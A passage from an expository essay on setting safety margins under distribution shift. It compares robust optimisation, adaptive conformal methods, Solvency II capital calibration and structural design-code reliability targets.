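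Now suppose the developer knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size. The guess determines one distribution. Its distance from the training distribution becomes the radius, and the plainly trained model's average loss under it becomes τ. Satisficing has the lower penalty, apart from sampling error, because DRO also guards against shifts of that size in every other direction. If the guess is too small, the DRO bound includes L times the part of the shift beyond the radius. This exceeds k × D whenever the radius is less than (1 − k/L) times the true shift. If k is 60% of L, for example, satisficing has the lower bound when the developer guesses less than 40% of the true shift.

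If the guess is correct or too large, the theory does not rank the methods, because DRO leaves no shift uncovered but satisficing has a lower penalty. DRO may also do better when the known direction is the worst one. All these comparisons are between upper limits on regret. Such limits ranked the decisions poorly in the one-point example, but Li and colleagues' simulations largely agree with the comparisons.

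Knowing the direction of the shift can matter far more than the choice of method. The vehicle needs a margin of about 206 m to guard against every distribution within 1 m, but only 6.15 m if every stop lengthens by the same amount.

### Distances between past periods and sites

One way to estimate a shift is to measure how much conditions have changed before. Kimura and Tamano do this for clinical trials that reuse control patients from an older trial. In their simulations, one version of the method sets the radius at 1.5 times the measured Wasserstein distance between the old and new patients. It then reduces the weight of the old data to allow for the worst drift within that radius.

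The choice of radius made a large difference in their real example, a trial of a drug for colorectal cancer. Tumours responded in 12.8% of the control patients, compared with 36.7% in an older trial, so the radius must be at least 0.239 to cover the change. With a radius of zero, the method borrowed the equivalent of 294 old patients, and the estimated benefit of the drug fell from 15.6 percentage points to 6.5. A radius of 0.05 reduced the borrowing to 12 patients and brought the estimate back to 15.0 points. At 0.10 and above, the method used none of the old data. Kimura and Tamano present the zero-radius result as a good balance between efficiency and validity, but a zero radius assumes no drift between two groups whose response rates differed by nearly 24 points.

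A developer who sets a margin before deployment has no data from after it, so they have to extrapolate from earlier changes. If the order of the changes carries no information, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of being larger than all of the past ten. Reducing that chance to 1 in 200 would take 199 past changes, and a new kind of change could still be larger than all of them.

Sampling error also distorts measured distances. Two sets of 20 stops from the same vehicle, with a standard deviation of 2 m, will differ by at least 0.5 m on average even if nothing has changed. The multiplier of 1.5 allows for the measured distance being too small, but its size is a judgement. Kimura and Tamano acknowledge that estimating the radius from data needs more theoretical work.

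*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead uses past forecast errors to train a model that predicts a high percentile of the next error, measured relative to the expected scatter. The prediction becomes the radius. For the 90th percentile, training penalizes a radius that is too small nine times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. This lets the radius respond to current conditions, but forecast errors include ordinary scatter as well as shift. Even if a forecaster predicts a normal distribution perfectly, 5% of errors will exceed 1.96 standard deviations, so a radius based on forecast errors would be large even if conditions never changed.

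### Stress scenarios

A developer with no useful history can describe a change and calculate its effects. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) applies this approach to choosing schools, villages or hospitals for an experiment. The researcher first names a threat, such as the policy later reaching poorer places than those in the study. They then set a limit on the Wasserstein distance and choose the sites that best represent the worst population within that limit.

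Bouyamourn models two kinds of change. In a drift, every site moves by the same amount, as when all schools become poorer. In a tilt, the sites stay the same but some kinds of site become more common. In the second case study, the original experiment found that small loans in rural Morocco raised profits from self-employment. Bouyamourn calculates that a tilt towards villages with less market potential would turn the average gain into a loss.

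Engineers could fit the vehicle with worn brakes, measure its stops and set the margin from those measurements, without using an ambiguity set. Converting a scenario to a radius can discard useful information. For example, the rainier region has a smaller Wasserstein distance than worn brakes but needs a larger margin.

Stress scenarios cover only the shifts that someone thinks of. Bouyamourn concedes that researchers can't realistically know the direction of a shift in advance, and that choosing the threats gives them leeway over the result. A developer can use a mild scenario to justify almost any margin they already wanted. Kimura and Tamano likewise warn that tuning a method on chosen scenarios gives no guarantee outside them.

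### Margins that widen after a miss

A developer who observes outcomes as they arrive can adjust the margin without estimating the shift in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from an ordinary conformal threshold. For a target miss rate α, this is the (1 − α) percentile of past errors. They replace α with a working level αₜ and update it after each outcome:

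αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which moves the threshold to a higher percentile and widens the margin. Each success narrows the margin slightly. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05, so nine successes cancel one miss.

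Suppose a vehicle starts with a margin of 2.56 m, which 10% of stops exceed. Worn brakes then lengthen every stop by 1 m, so 22% of stops exceed the margin. The rule has to lower the working level from 10% to 3.7% to reach the correct margin of 3.56 m. If the list of past errors stays the same, the rule takes about 70 stops on average to make half of this adjustment. Updating the list with recent errors speeds up the adjustment.

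The long-run miss rate approaches the target under any sequence of shifts. If the working level falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and the next outcome cannot miss, so the level has to rise again. A similar limit applies above 1. Because the level can never drift far, misses and successes must balance at close to the target rate. After T outcomes, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most:

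(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the settings above, the gap is at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 points after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual conformal one, because it applies only on average over the stream of data. The misses could all come in one bad period. When Gibbs and Candès predicted stock market volatility, their rule kept coverage near its 90% target for Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level did not. But they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, which could hide a few bad weeks.

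The step size is hard to choose because the best value depends on how quickly conditions are changing, which the developer does not know. A very small step makes the rule behave like a fixed threshold, while a large one makes the margin swing between too wide and too narrow. A rule can also meet its target because its errors cancel out, even if the margin is never right.

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, remove the need to know the rate of change by running several copies of the rule with different step sizes. They pick a copy at random, favouring those that have done well recently. After each outcome, they also share a little weight equally among all the copies, so that a step size that did badly in calm conditions can quickly regain favour after an abrupt change. The rule still reacts only after conditions have changed.

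Developers can adjust a DRO radius in a similar way. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) multiplies a baseline radius by a factor that it updates using only data from past months. The paper calls its choice of radius an empirical tuning rule and does not claim that it guarantees coverage.

Adaptive margins work best when misses are frequent and do little harm. With a target of 0.5% and a step size of 0.005, one miss lowers the working level from 0.5% to 0.0025%, a percentile that would take about 40,000 past errors to estimate. A second miss immediately afterwards makes the margin infinite for nearly 200 stops, during which the vehicle could not drive. A smaller step avoids these jumps but adapts the margin more slowly. Guaranteeing a miss rate within half a percentage point of the target takes 40,000 stops with a step of 0.005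 and about 2 million with 0.0001.

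## Fixing a tail probability by regulation: insurance capital

Insurers cannot safely wait for a miss before widening the margin, because a single miss can bankrupt the firm. Customers pay premiums long before some claims fall due, and most cannot judge whether the company will still be able to pay. If every insurer chose its own probability of failure, customers comparing prices would not know how much safety each included. Regulators therefore set one probability of failure for every firm.

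Under Solvency II, which has applied in the European Union since 2016, each insurer must hold enough capital, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, to cover the 99.5% VaR of its losses over one year. It can calculate this amount with a standard formula or an internal model that its supervisor has approved. An insurer with €100 million of capital and a VaR of €80 million has a ratio of 125%, which supervisors can compare with other insurers' ratios. If the ratio falls below 100%, the insurer must produce a recovery plan within two months and normally has six months to restore its capital.

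The previous rules, Solvency I, used fixed ratios and ignored investment risk. Two insurers could both meet them and have very different chances of failing, just as two structures with the same safety factor can.

### How the EU arrived at 99.5%

The 99.5% confidence level began as a working hypothesis in July 2005, according to the European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007). The Commission accepted that no rules could prevent every failure, so the level had to be below 100%. In 2006, supervisors ran a trial in 24 countries and compared the capital needed at that level with existing requirements. For non-life insurers, which cover risks such as fire and motor accidents, the new requirement was 2.5 to 4.5 times the old one. The effective increase was much smaller, because insurers' valuations of assets and liabilities under the old rules already included hidden prudence.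 On average, insurers already held enough capital, although some small specialised firms would have had to raise more.

The trial suggested that the industry could afford 99.5%, but not that 99.5% was better than 99% or 99.9%. The Commission compared 99.5% only with a "more onerous" and a "less onerous" standard, and didn't give a number for either. In its scoring table, the Commission gave the looser standard ten plus signs, 99.5% seven and the stricter standard four. But the looser standard scored zero for effectiveness in protecting policyholders. The Commission chose 99.5% to balance policyholder protection with the international competitiveness of European insurers.

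The Commission also wrote that 99.5% "is believed to roughly correspond" to a BBB credit rating. It describes Standard & Poor's BBB rating as capital of 100% to 125% of the minimum considered necessary, an A rating as 125% to 150%, and a BB rating as less than 100%. These ranges compare amounts of capital, and the Commission gives no failure rates for BBB insurers. The rating therefore helps to explain the standard to investors but does not show that 0.5% is the right probability.

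Banking rules of the time took the same approach with different numbers. They used a 99.9% confidence level over one year for credit and operational risk, and three times the ten-day loss at the 99% confidence level for market risk. The Commission notes that supporters usually justified the 99.9% level by the need for financial stability.

The Commission interprets 0.5% in two ways: a given insurer is expected to fail once in 200 years, or one insurer in 200 is expected to fail each year. An insurer that held exactly the required capital every year would have a 14% chance of failing during a 30-year contract, if the years were independent.

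The Commission reports little criticism of the 99.5% figure itself. Stakeholders who thought the equity stress too high objected to how the Commission's advisers had derived it, not to the target. Many supervisors wanted expected shortfall instead of value-at-risk (VaR), because extreme events can bankrupt an insurer that is already weak. The Commission kept VaR, which most insurers and banks already used, but allowed internal models to use another measure if it protected policyholders equally well.

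### From a share index to an equity stress

The standard formula turns the 99.5% target into a set of stresses, each a sudden change in one risk. For equities, the stress is a percentage fall in share prices, and the insurer calculates how much capital it would lose.

The Committee of European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Supervisors (CEIOPS) derived this percentage from the MSCI World index, which covers shares in 23 developed countries. Its *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010) used data from 1973 to 2009. CEIOPS calculated the return over a one-year window, then moved the window forward one day at a time, recalculating the return until it reached the end of the data. Only 0.5% of these one-year returns were losses greater than 44.25%.

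A normal curve gives a smaller loss. The yearly returns had a mean of 7.43% and a standard deviation of 18.16%, so the 99.5% loss would be 2.576 × 18.16 − 7.43, or about 39.3%. CEIOPS rejected this figure because the actual returns had a heavier lower tail than a normal curve. Most of its members supported a stress of 45%, a minority supported 39%, and one country supported the 32% used in an earlier trial.

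| Equity stress for developed markets | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|
| Trial in 2006 | 40% |
| Trial before the 2010 advice | 32% |
| Normal curve fitted to 1973–2009 | 39.3% |
| Observed returns, 1973–2009 | 44.25% |
| CEIOPS's majority advice | 45% |
| Final rules, before market adjustment | 39% |

The target stayed at 99.5% over one year while the stress moved from 40% to 32%, then 45%, then 39%. A public target probability therefore constrains the size of the stress much less than it appears to. Yearly falls of more than 39% made up between 1% and 2.5% of CEIOPS's sample. If the future resembles that sample, losses will exceed the basic 39% stress at least twice as often as the target allows. Including dividends reduced the 99.5% loss in CEIOPS's monthly data only from 43.7% to 42.1%, which is still above the basic stress.

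For other equities, CEIOPS had to combine very different investments. The 99.5% losses were 69% for private equity, 64% for emerging markets, 59% for commodities and 23% for hedge funds. CEIOPS thought the private equity figure too high and the hedge fund figure too low, and it recommended a single stress of 55%. The final rules set it at 49%.

Some insurers feared that the stresses were too severe. One respondent in CEIOPS's *Summary of Comments on Consultation Paper 70* worried that the market stresses might, when combined, be more prudent than a 99.5% confidence level over one year.

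### A stress that moves with the market

A fixed stress can make a crash worse. When share prices fall, insurers lose capital, and some may have to sell shares to meet the requirement. If many sell at once, prices fall further and other insurers lose capital too. The rules therefore lower the stress after prices fall and raise it after they rise.

CEIOPS's version compared the share index with its recent average and limited the adjustment to 10 percentage points in either direction. At the end of 2008, during the financial crisis, a 22-day average would have raised the stress by 3 points, while a 260-day average (one year of trading) would have lowered it by the full 10. In June 2003, as markets began to recover from an earlier crash, the longer average would have raised the stress by 9 points while insurers might still have been fragile. CEIOPS recommended the one-year average, although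 the adjustment then hit one of its limits about a third of the time. It also warned that lowering the stress when share prices fell might encourage insurers to take on too many shares.

The final rules use a three-year average:

adjustment = ½ × [ (index − three-year average) / three-year average − 8% ]

The 8% is included because a rising index is normally above its own past average. The stress is 39% when the index is 8% above the average and 35% when the two are equal. The 10-point limits still apply. If the index is 20% below the average, the formula gives −14 points, which is limited to −10, so the stress is 29%. If the index is 28% or more above the average, the stress is at its maximum of 49%.

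The adjustment works in the opposite direction to Gibbs and Candès's rule, which assumes that the margin does not affect the outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for one vehicle's stopping distance, but insurers own enough shares for their reactions to affect prices. The adjustment uses only the level of the index, not an estimate of the chance of a further fall, so it does not show that shares have become safer after a crash.

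### Combining stresses through correlations

The largest losses on different risks rarely all occur in the same year, so adding up the stresses would overstate the capital an insurer needs. The standard formula combines two losses, A and B, by using a correlation ρ:

combined loss = √(A² + B² + 2ρAB)

A correlation of 1 gives the full sum, and lower correlations give less. Standard deviations combine in the same way. If the losses are jointly normal with mean zero, VaR is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so the formula gives the exact VaR of the total.

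Suppose an insurer has €100 million in shares from developed markets and €50 million in other equities. With no market adjustment, the two stresses cost it €39 million and €24.5 million. The rules set the correlation at 0.75, which gives a combined loss of €59.6 million instead of the €63.5 million from adding the two losses.

CEIOPS had kept the correlation of 0.75 from an earlier trial. It estimated the tail correlation between the MSCI World index and each type of other equity as 0.84 for private equity, 0.77 for hedge funds, 0.45 for commodities and −0.53 for emerging markets. No single number fits all four estimates, so 0.75 is largely a judgement.

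Correlations matter more when the formula combines broad categories. The rules set a correlation of 0.25 between market losses and non-life insurance losses. If each loss would cost an insurer €60 million, the combined requirement is €95 million, about a fifth less than the €120 million needed to cover both at once.

Extreme events can link risks that seem unrelated in ordinary years. Heath, Campbell and colleagues (2009), a group of UK actuaries, give the example of a major earthquake in *What is a 1-in-200?*. The earthquake would cause large claims, but it could also disrupt investment markets and bankrupt the reinsurers that were meant to share the cost. They suggest modelling such chains of cause and effect directly, because a single correlation cannot show how the links change in a crisis.

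### A 1-in-200 loss from a few decades of data

The equity sample contains thousands of yearly returns, but most of them overlap. A window that starts on Tuesday shares almost all its days with one that starts on Monday. CEIOPS chose overlapping windows to use as much data as possible and acknowledged that they could distort the result. The sample covers only about 36 separate years, and the ten worst yearly returns all come from the same crash, in windows that ended between October 2008 and March 2009.

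If the years were independent, a sample of 36 would have only about a one in six chance of including a 1-in-200 year. The conformal method that needed 598 test stops would need nearly 600 years of returns, so any estimate from a shorter record requires assumptions about the tail.

Equities are among the better documented risks. Heath and colleagues point out that an underwriting syndicate at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, had at most 16 years of its own data. In their example, claims as a percentage of premiums have a true mean and standard deviation of 50% each. The standard deviation measured over 16 years has only a one in three chance of lying between 40% and 60%, and the same chance of being either below 30% or above 70%.

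The insurer will also have changed its customers, contracts and prices during those years, so the actuary has to decide which old losses are still relevant. Including market disasters from before the firm's records began can double or triple the most extreme losses in the model. Heath and colleagues call the result "at least as much art as science". They also warn that a more sophisticated model may only seem more accurate, and that managers may then rely on it too much.

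CEIOPS's interest rate data covered about 30 years of European experience, which did not include a long period of falling prices like Japan's in the 1990s. The interest rate stress was a percentage of the current rate, so it became small when rates were low. For a ten-year rate of 2%, a 34% cut would leave 1.32%, which CEIOPS thought too mild for a 200-year event. It suggested that the stress should always lower rates by at least one percentage point, but not below zero. CEIOPS called this minimum pragmatic and chose it because of Japan's experience, rather than deriving it from a percentile of the European data.

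CEIOPS expected to improve its calibrations as more data became available. But each year adds only one independent yearly return, and older returns may become less relevant.

### Switzerland's expected shortfall

The Swiss Solvency Test requires insurers to hold capital equal to their 99% expected shortfall over one year, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. The 99% marks only where the averaging starts, so the lower percentage does not make the standard weaker.

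| Distribution of losses | EU: 99.5% VaR | Switzerland: 99% expected shortfall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.58 standard deviations | 2.67 standard deviations | 3% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 5.84 scale units | 7.00 scale units | 20% |

A scale unit is the number that stretches or shrinks the Student's t curve. It is smaller than the curve's standard deviation, so the two rows are not directly comparable. The Swiss margin grows more than the EU margin when tails are heavy. For stopping errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, switching from the normal curve to the Student's t raises the EU margin from 5.15 m to 6.74 m and the Swiss margin from 5.33 m to 8.09 m.

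The European Commission argued that the choice between VaR and expected shortfall did not affect the overall level of capital, because regulators could lower the confidence level for expected shortfall until the two matched. But a given confidence level makes them match for only one shape of tail. Expected shortfall at 98.7% equals the 99.5% VaR under the normal curve but exceeds it by 9% under the Student's t.

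VaR can also miss a risk entirely. Suppose two independent contracts each have a 0.4% chance of losing €100 million and otherwise lose nothing. The 99.5% VaR of each contract is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 0.5%. The chance that at least one contract loses money is about 0.8%, so the 99.5% VaR of the pair is €100 million, as if combining the contracts had created the risk. By contrast, the 99% expected shortfall is €40 million for each contract and €80 million for the pair.

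But to calculate expected shortfall, insurers must estimate the losses beyond the percentile, where data are scarcest. The Commission gave the example of a hurricane like Katrina, which it said happens only once in 35 years, and warned that insurers would have to make haphazard assumptions about such events. This objection is fair, although the 99.5% VaR also lies beyond most insurers' records.

The choice of measure would have mattered little in CEIOPS's equity sample. The percentiles CEIOPS published imply a 99% expected shortfall of between 43% and 48%, compared with a 99.5% VaR of 44.25%. Lowering the stress from 45% to 39% may have changed the margin more than switching to the Swiss measure would have.

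### A 200-year event in a changing world

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that no one can calculate a 200-year loss scientifically. Two hundred years before Solvency II, Europe was ending the Napoleonic Wars and had no cars, electricity networks or digital markets. Many insurers have only about 15 years of archived data, and their contracts and customers keep changing. Analysts fit a curve to a few ordinary years and extend it to events unlike any in the data.

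His best argument is that past returns cannot show what would follow a crash outside the sample, because that depends on how people and institutions react to it. Suppose share prices fall by 50% in a year. The fall might start a panic that takes the loss to at least 80%, in which case the true distribution has a bump around 80%. Or authorities might suspend trading and inject money into the economy, in which case losses much larger than 50% would hardly ever occur.

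Extreme value theory provides a mathematical basis for extending a curve beyond the data, so Frezal goes too far in saying that there is none. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far tails of many distributions take one of a few known shapes. Insurers use it, but it requires enough extreme observations and a distribution that stays the same. In Frezal's examples of panic and intervention, the distribution changes partway along the tail.

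The appeal to Napoleon also depends on how one reads "1 in 200". Heath and colleagues prefer to read it as a 0.5% chance of failure over the next year, given what the insurer knows about current conditions, and reject the idea of a loss that returns every 200 years. Their reading does not assume that conditions stay the same for 200 years, but it is still very hard to check because one insurer provides only one result a year.

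Counting failures across many insurers is a weaker test of the standard than it seems, because a market crash hits them all together. If 2,000 insurers each had a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, about ten would fail in an average year, but there could be decades with almost no failures and then one year with hundreds. A long period with few failures would therefore not show that the standard was strict enough.

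The main defence of 99.5% is that it works as a common yardstick even if it is a poor forecast. The Commission wanted one clear measure so that it could compare the standard formula with each firm's internal model. International supervisors made a similar case for the Insurance Capital Standard, a global standard for large insurance groups that they adopted in December 2024, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025). Insurance Europe's *Response to IAIS consultation on draft criteria to assess comparability* quotes their aim as "a common language for supervisory discussions".

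A capital formula can be useful even if it understates every risk by the same proportion, since it still ranks insurers correctly. It fails if it understates some risks more than others, because insurers then have a reason to take on the risks it understates most, and can raise their ratios without becoming safer. For example, the Commission warned that a badly calibrated equity stress could push insurers out of shares and into bonds. Internal models also make insurers harder to compare, because two firms can aim for the same 99.5% level with different data and assumptions.

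A capital requirement used as a yardstick for comparing insurers also sets how much capital each must hold. Supervisors intervene when an insurer's capital falls below the requirement, so an error in the stress changes when they act as well as how firms compare. Frezal wants insurers to state their margins of error openly and to watch for dangers that the models leave out. Solvency II partly provides for this by requiring each insurer to carry out its own risk and solvency assessment. During the Commission's 2025 consultation on changes to the detailed rules, the Actuarial Association of Europe argued that any reduction in capital should come with more accountability through these assessments (*European Commission Consultation on the Solvency II Delegated Regulation*, 2025).

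## Matching past practice: structural design codes

Structural engineers, like insurers, have little data on the extremes they must guard against. A building may stand for 50 years without meeting the worst storm it could face, and engineers can rarely test a finished bridge to failure. But they have many thousands of structures that have stood for decades. Structural codes set minimum strengths for buildings and bridges. Insurance regulators started from a probability of failure, whereas code writers have mostly calculated the probability of failure for designs that people already accept, then written new rules to match it.

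The argument for this method is that old structures have been tested by real storms, crowds and workmanship, including effects that no calculation covers. A guide to calibrating bridge codes from the National Academies Press concludes that if existing structures perform acceptably, a new code does not need a larger margin. The guide advises code writers to lean towards past successful practice where the statistics are doubtful.

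### From one safety factor to several

Until the 1960s, most codes used allowable stress design. Engineers calculated the stress that the expected loads would cause and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress the material could bear. A limit of 60% gives a safety factor of 5/3. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Bruce Ellingwood's retrospective from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes these factors as value judgements based on experience, and no one knew how likely a structure designed this way was to fail.

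A single safety factor can badly overstate safety when loads oppose each other. In an example from the 1980 National Bureau of Standards report, a structure's weight puts 400 pounds per square inch (psi) of compression on one point, while the wind puts 500 psi of tension on it. The net tension is 100 psi and the material can bear 200 psi, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by 20%, its tension becomes 600 psi and the net tension reaches the material's limit of 200 psi.

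Load and resistance factor design applies a separate factor to each quantity. For a floor, the American rule takes this form:

φ × nominal strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

The dead load is the permanent weight, and the live load comes from people and their belongings. The live load has a larger load factor because it is less predictable. Its coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the dead load. The resistance factor φ is usually below 1 and allows for members that are weaker than their nominal strength.

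When wind opposes weight, the 1980 rules multiply the weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3. In the example above, the calculated tension becomes 650 − 360 = 290 psi, so the design fails the check.

### The lognormal formula

To choose these factors, code writers use the reliability index. Theodore Galambos and Mayasandra Ravindra based their version on lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a normal curve. Failure occurs when the load exceeds the strength, which makes the logarithm of strength divided by load negative. The index is the approximate mean of this logarithm divided by its approximate standard deviation:

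β = ln(mean strength / mean load) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

V_R and V_Q are the coefficients of variation of strength and load. Suppose the mean strength is twice the mean load, V_R is 0.13 and V_Q is 0.20. The numerator is 0.693 and the denominator is 0.239, so the index is 2.9 and the probability of failure is about 0.2%.

| Case | Mean strength / mean load | Load variation | Index | Failure probability |
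|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| More variable load | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 1.7% |
| More variable load, stronger structure | 2.59 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| Mean load 15% higher | 1.74 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 1.0% |

Raising the load variation to 0.30 makes failure about nine times as likely, even though the ratio of strength to load is still 2. Restoring the original reliability index requires 29% more strength.

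The strength variation of 0.13 is realistic for steel beams. In *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, Galambos combines a variation of 0.07 in how well theory predicts beam tests, 0.10 in the strength of the steel and 0.05 in the beam's dimensions. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.13.

Galambos then compares designs for one beam that spans two bays of a building. The 1978 allowable stress rules gave a beam with an index of 5.6. An alternative set of rules in the same specification gave a beam with an index of 3.5 and about a fifth less steel, as did the proposed load and resistance factors. Engineers following the same specification could therefore get very different margins, depending on which rules they used.

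Simple formulas for the index can give different values for the same failure, depending on how it is expressed mathematically. For one steel beam, the National Bureau of Standards report obtained 3.97 from a formula based on normal distributions when it expressed failure in terms of strength, and 4.28 when it expressed it in terms of stress. For the calibration, Ellingwood, Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell used an iterative method that avoids this problem. They measured all variables in standard deviations from their means and searched for the combination closest to the means at which the beam would fail. The index is the distance to that point, which was 5.14 for this beam.

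### Calibration step by step

The 1980 report covered steel, concrete, aluminium, timber and masonry. Its procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the mean and variation of each type of load and strength.
2. Calculate the reliability index of typical members that meet the existing codes.
3. Choose target indices near the values that those members already have.
4. Solve for the load and resistance factors that come closest to the targets across common designs.
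5. Calculate the indices of members designed with the new factors, and check that they are close to the targets.

The existing indices ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for some masonry walls. Many beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0 under common loads, and engineers generally agreed that these designs were satisfactory. Ellingwood and colleagues therefore chose the following targets for a 50-year period. The probabilities come from applying the normal curve to each index.

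| Loads | Target index | Calculated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weight plus occupants or snow | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| Weight, occupants and wind | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Weight, occupants and earthquake | 1.75 | 4% |

Taken literally, these targets mean that a member is about 30 times as likely to fail under earthquake loads as under ordinary weight. Ellingwood and colleagues kept the lower targets despite this result, because existing structures did not seem to be having problems with wind or earthquakes. They suspected that the calculations left out helpful effects, such as cladding that carries part of the wind load. They challenged the profession to explain the difference or agree to raise the margins.

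To find the factors, they calculated the strength that each design needed to meet its target exactly, and the strength that a proposed set of factors would require. They then minimized the squared differences between the two, giving more weight to common designs. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but they doubted that engineers would accept a number that low, so they fixed it at 1.2. With 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, the best resistance factor was 0.78 for steel beams and 0.81 for typical reinforced concrete beams. Designers apply these factors without having to calculate probabilities.

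The US highway bridge code, first published in this form in 1994, followed the same approach. *AASHTO LRFD* (Dennis Mertz, ASPIRE, 2008) describes the calibration. Code writers analysed a sample of bridges that met the older rules, found an average failure rate of about 2 in 10,000 for individual members (a reliability index of 3.5), and made that rate the target for new bridges. Some existing short bridges had calculated failure rates as high as 6 in 100, or 300 times the target, yet engineers did not consider them unsafe.

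The National Academies Press guide allows code writers to set the acceptable level at the lower end of the existing indices instead of the average. If the short bridges are safe enough, an index of 1.5 would be acceptable and the target of 3.5 would be far too strict. The record of surviving bridges is consistent with both targets, so code writers have to use judgement to choose between them.

### Why the probabilities are nominal

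Code writers call these failure probabilities nominal or notional, meaning they are useful for comparing designs but do not predict how many structures will fail. One reason is that they depend heavily on the assumed distributions. In the example with a load variation of 0.30, replacing the lognormal curves with normal ones lowers the failure probability from 1.7% to 0.6%, even though the means and standard deviations stay the same.

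The probabilities are also for single members. Mertz points out that when one girder of a bridge begins to give way, a concrete deck can transfer its load to the neighbouring girders. The whole bridge can therefore be much safer than its weakest member. But the calculations exclude human error, which Galambos considers the source of actual structural failures.

A wrong probability can still lead to a sensible margin, because analysts make the same mistake when they set the target and when they design to it. Suppose they believe that the load variation is 0.20 when it is really 0.30. They calculate an index of 2.9 for existing structures whose mean strength is twice the mean load, and they adopt 2.9 as the target. New structures of the same kind then also need a mean strength of twice the mean load to meet the target. Their true failure probability is 1.7% instead of the calculated 0.2%, but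 that is also the true failure probability of the existing structures.

The errors no longer cancel if the structures change. Suppose a new material has a strength variation of only 0.05. The analysts would calculate that a ratio of 1.82 is enough to reach the target index of 2.9. Because they still underestimate the load variation, the true failure probability would rise to about 2.4%, even though the calculated index would be unchanged.

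This is why targets are hard to transfer from one analysis to another. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) cites a warning in the international standard ISO 2394 that engineers should always consider a specified failure probability together with the models used to calculate it.

### European targets and the latest revisions

The Eurocodes, the structural codes used across Europe, set higher targets for structures whose failure would do more harm. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, lists the values from the original basis-of-design code, EN 1990:

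| Consequences of failure | Index, one year | Index, 50 years | Nominal failure probability, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Medium | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| High | 5.2 | 4.3 | 9 in 1,000,000 |

The one-year and 50-year indices describe roughly the same reliability if failures in different years are independent. According to *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’* (Formichi, 2025), 3.8 remains the central reference value, but national authorities can choose their own targets. ISO 2394 bases its targets on costs and recommends a one-year index of 4.2 for comparable consequences, which corresponds to a nominal failure probability about ten times that of the Eurocodes.

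Some structures that meet the Eurocodes fall short of the target reliability index of 3.8. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) analysed 810 design cases under the three rules that countries can use to combine loads. The average 50-year indices were 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target. Under the rule with the highest average, individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, so their nominal failure probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2,000. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* found instead that average indices generally exceeded the target, but the indices varied widely and many designs were still below 3.8. Both analyses show that the current factors produce uneven margins.

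Köhler and colleagues then calculated factors that would make reliability more uniform. The existing factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for all variable loads. The new ones are 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for loads from occupants and their belongings, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The new factors reduced the standard deviation of the reliability indices from 0.46 to 0.24.

The change would raise the required strength by 35% for a light roof whose snow load is twice its permanent load, and lower it by 8% for a heavy concrete floor whose permanent load is four times its occupancy load.

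Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues discuss similar factors in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* but advise caution about such a large change. As Formichi quotes them, they question the theoretical basis, see no unsatisfactory track record that would make the change urgent, and warn of far-reaching economic consequences. They consider the existing factors an acceptable compromise. As in 1980, code writers gave the record of existing structures more weight than a calculation that called for larger margins.

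The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps the partial factor method and the recommended factor of 1.35 for permanent loads. According to Genorma's *EN 1990:2023* (2023), the new EN 1990 appeared in March 2023 and adds classes for the least and most serious consequences of failure. The numbers may still change. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of targets and load factors as ongoing, and Standards Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)* reports that work on the first amendments has begun.

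In *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, Nowak and Iatsko (2017) found that the 2014 US bridge code still relied on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s. They calculated that the best load and resistance factors were both about 10% lower than those in the code. Adopting both would change the required strength little, because a lower load factor reduces it and a lower resistance factor increases it.

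### What survival leaves unknown

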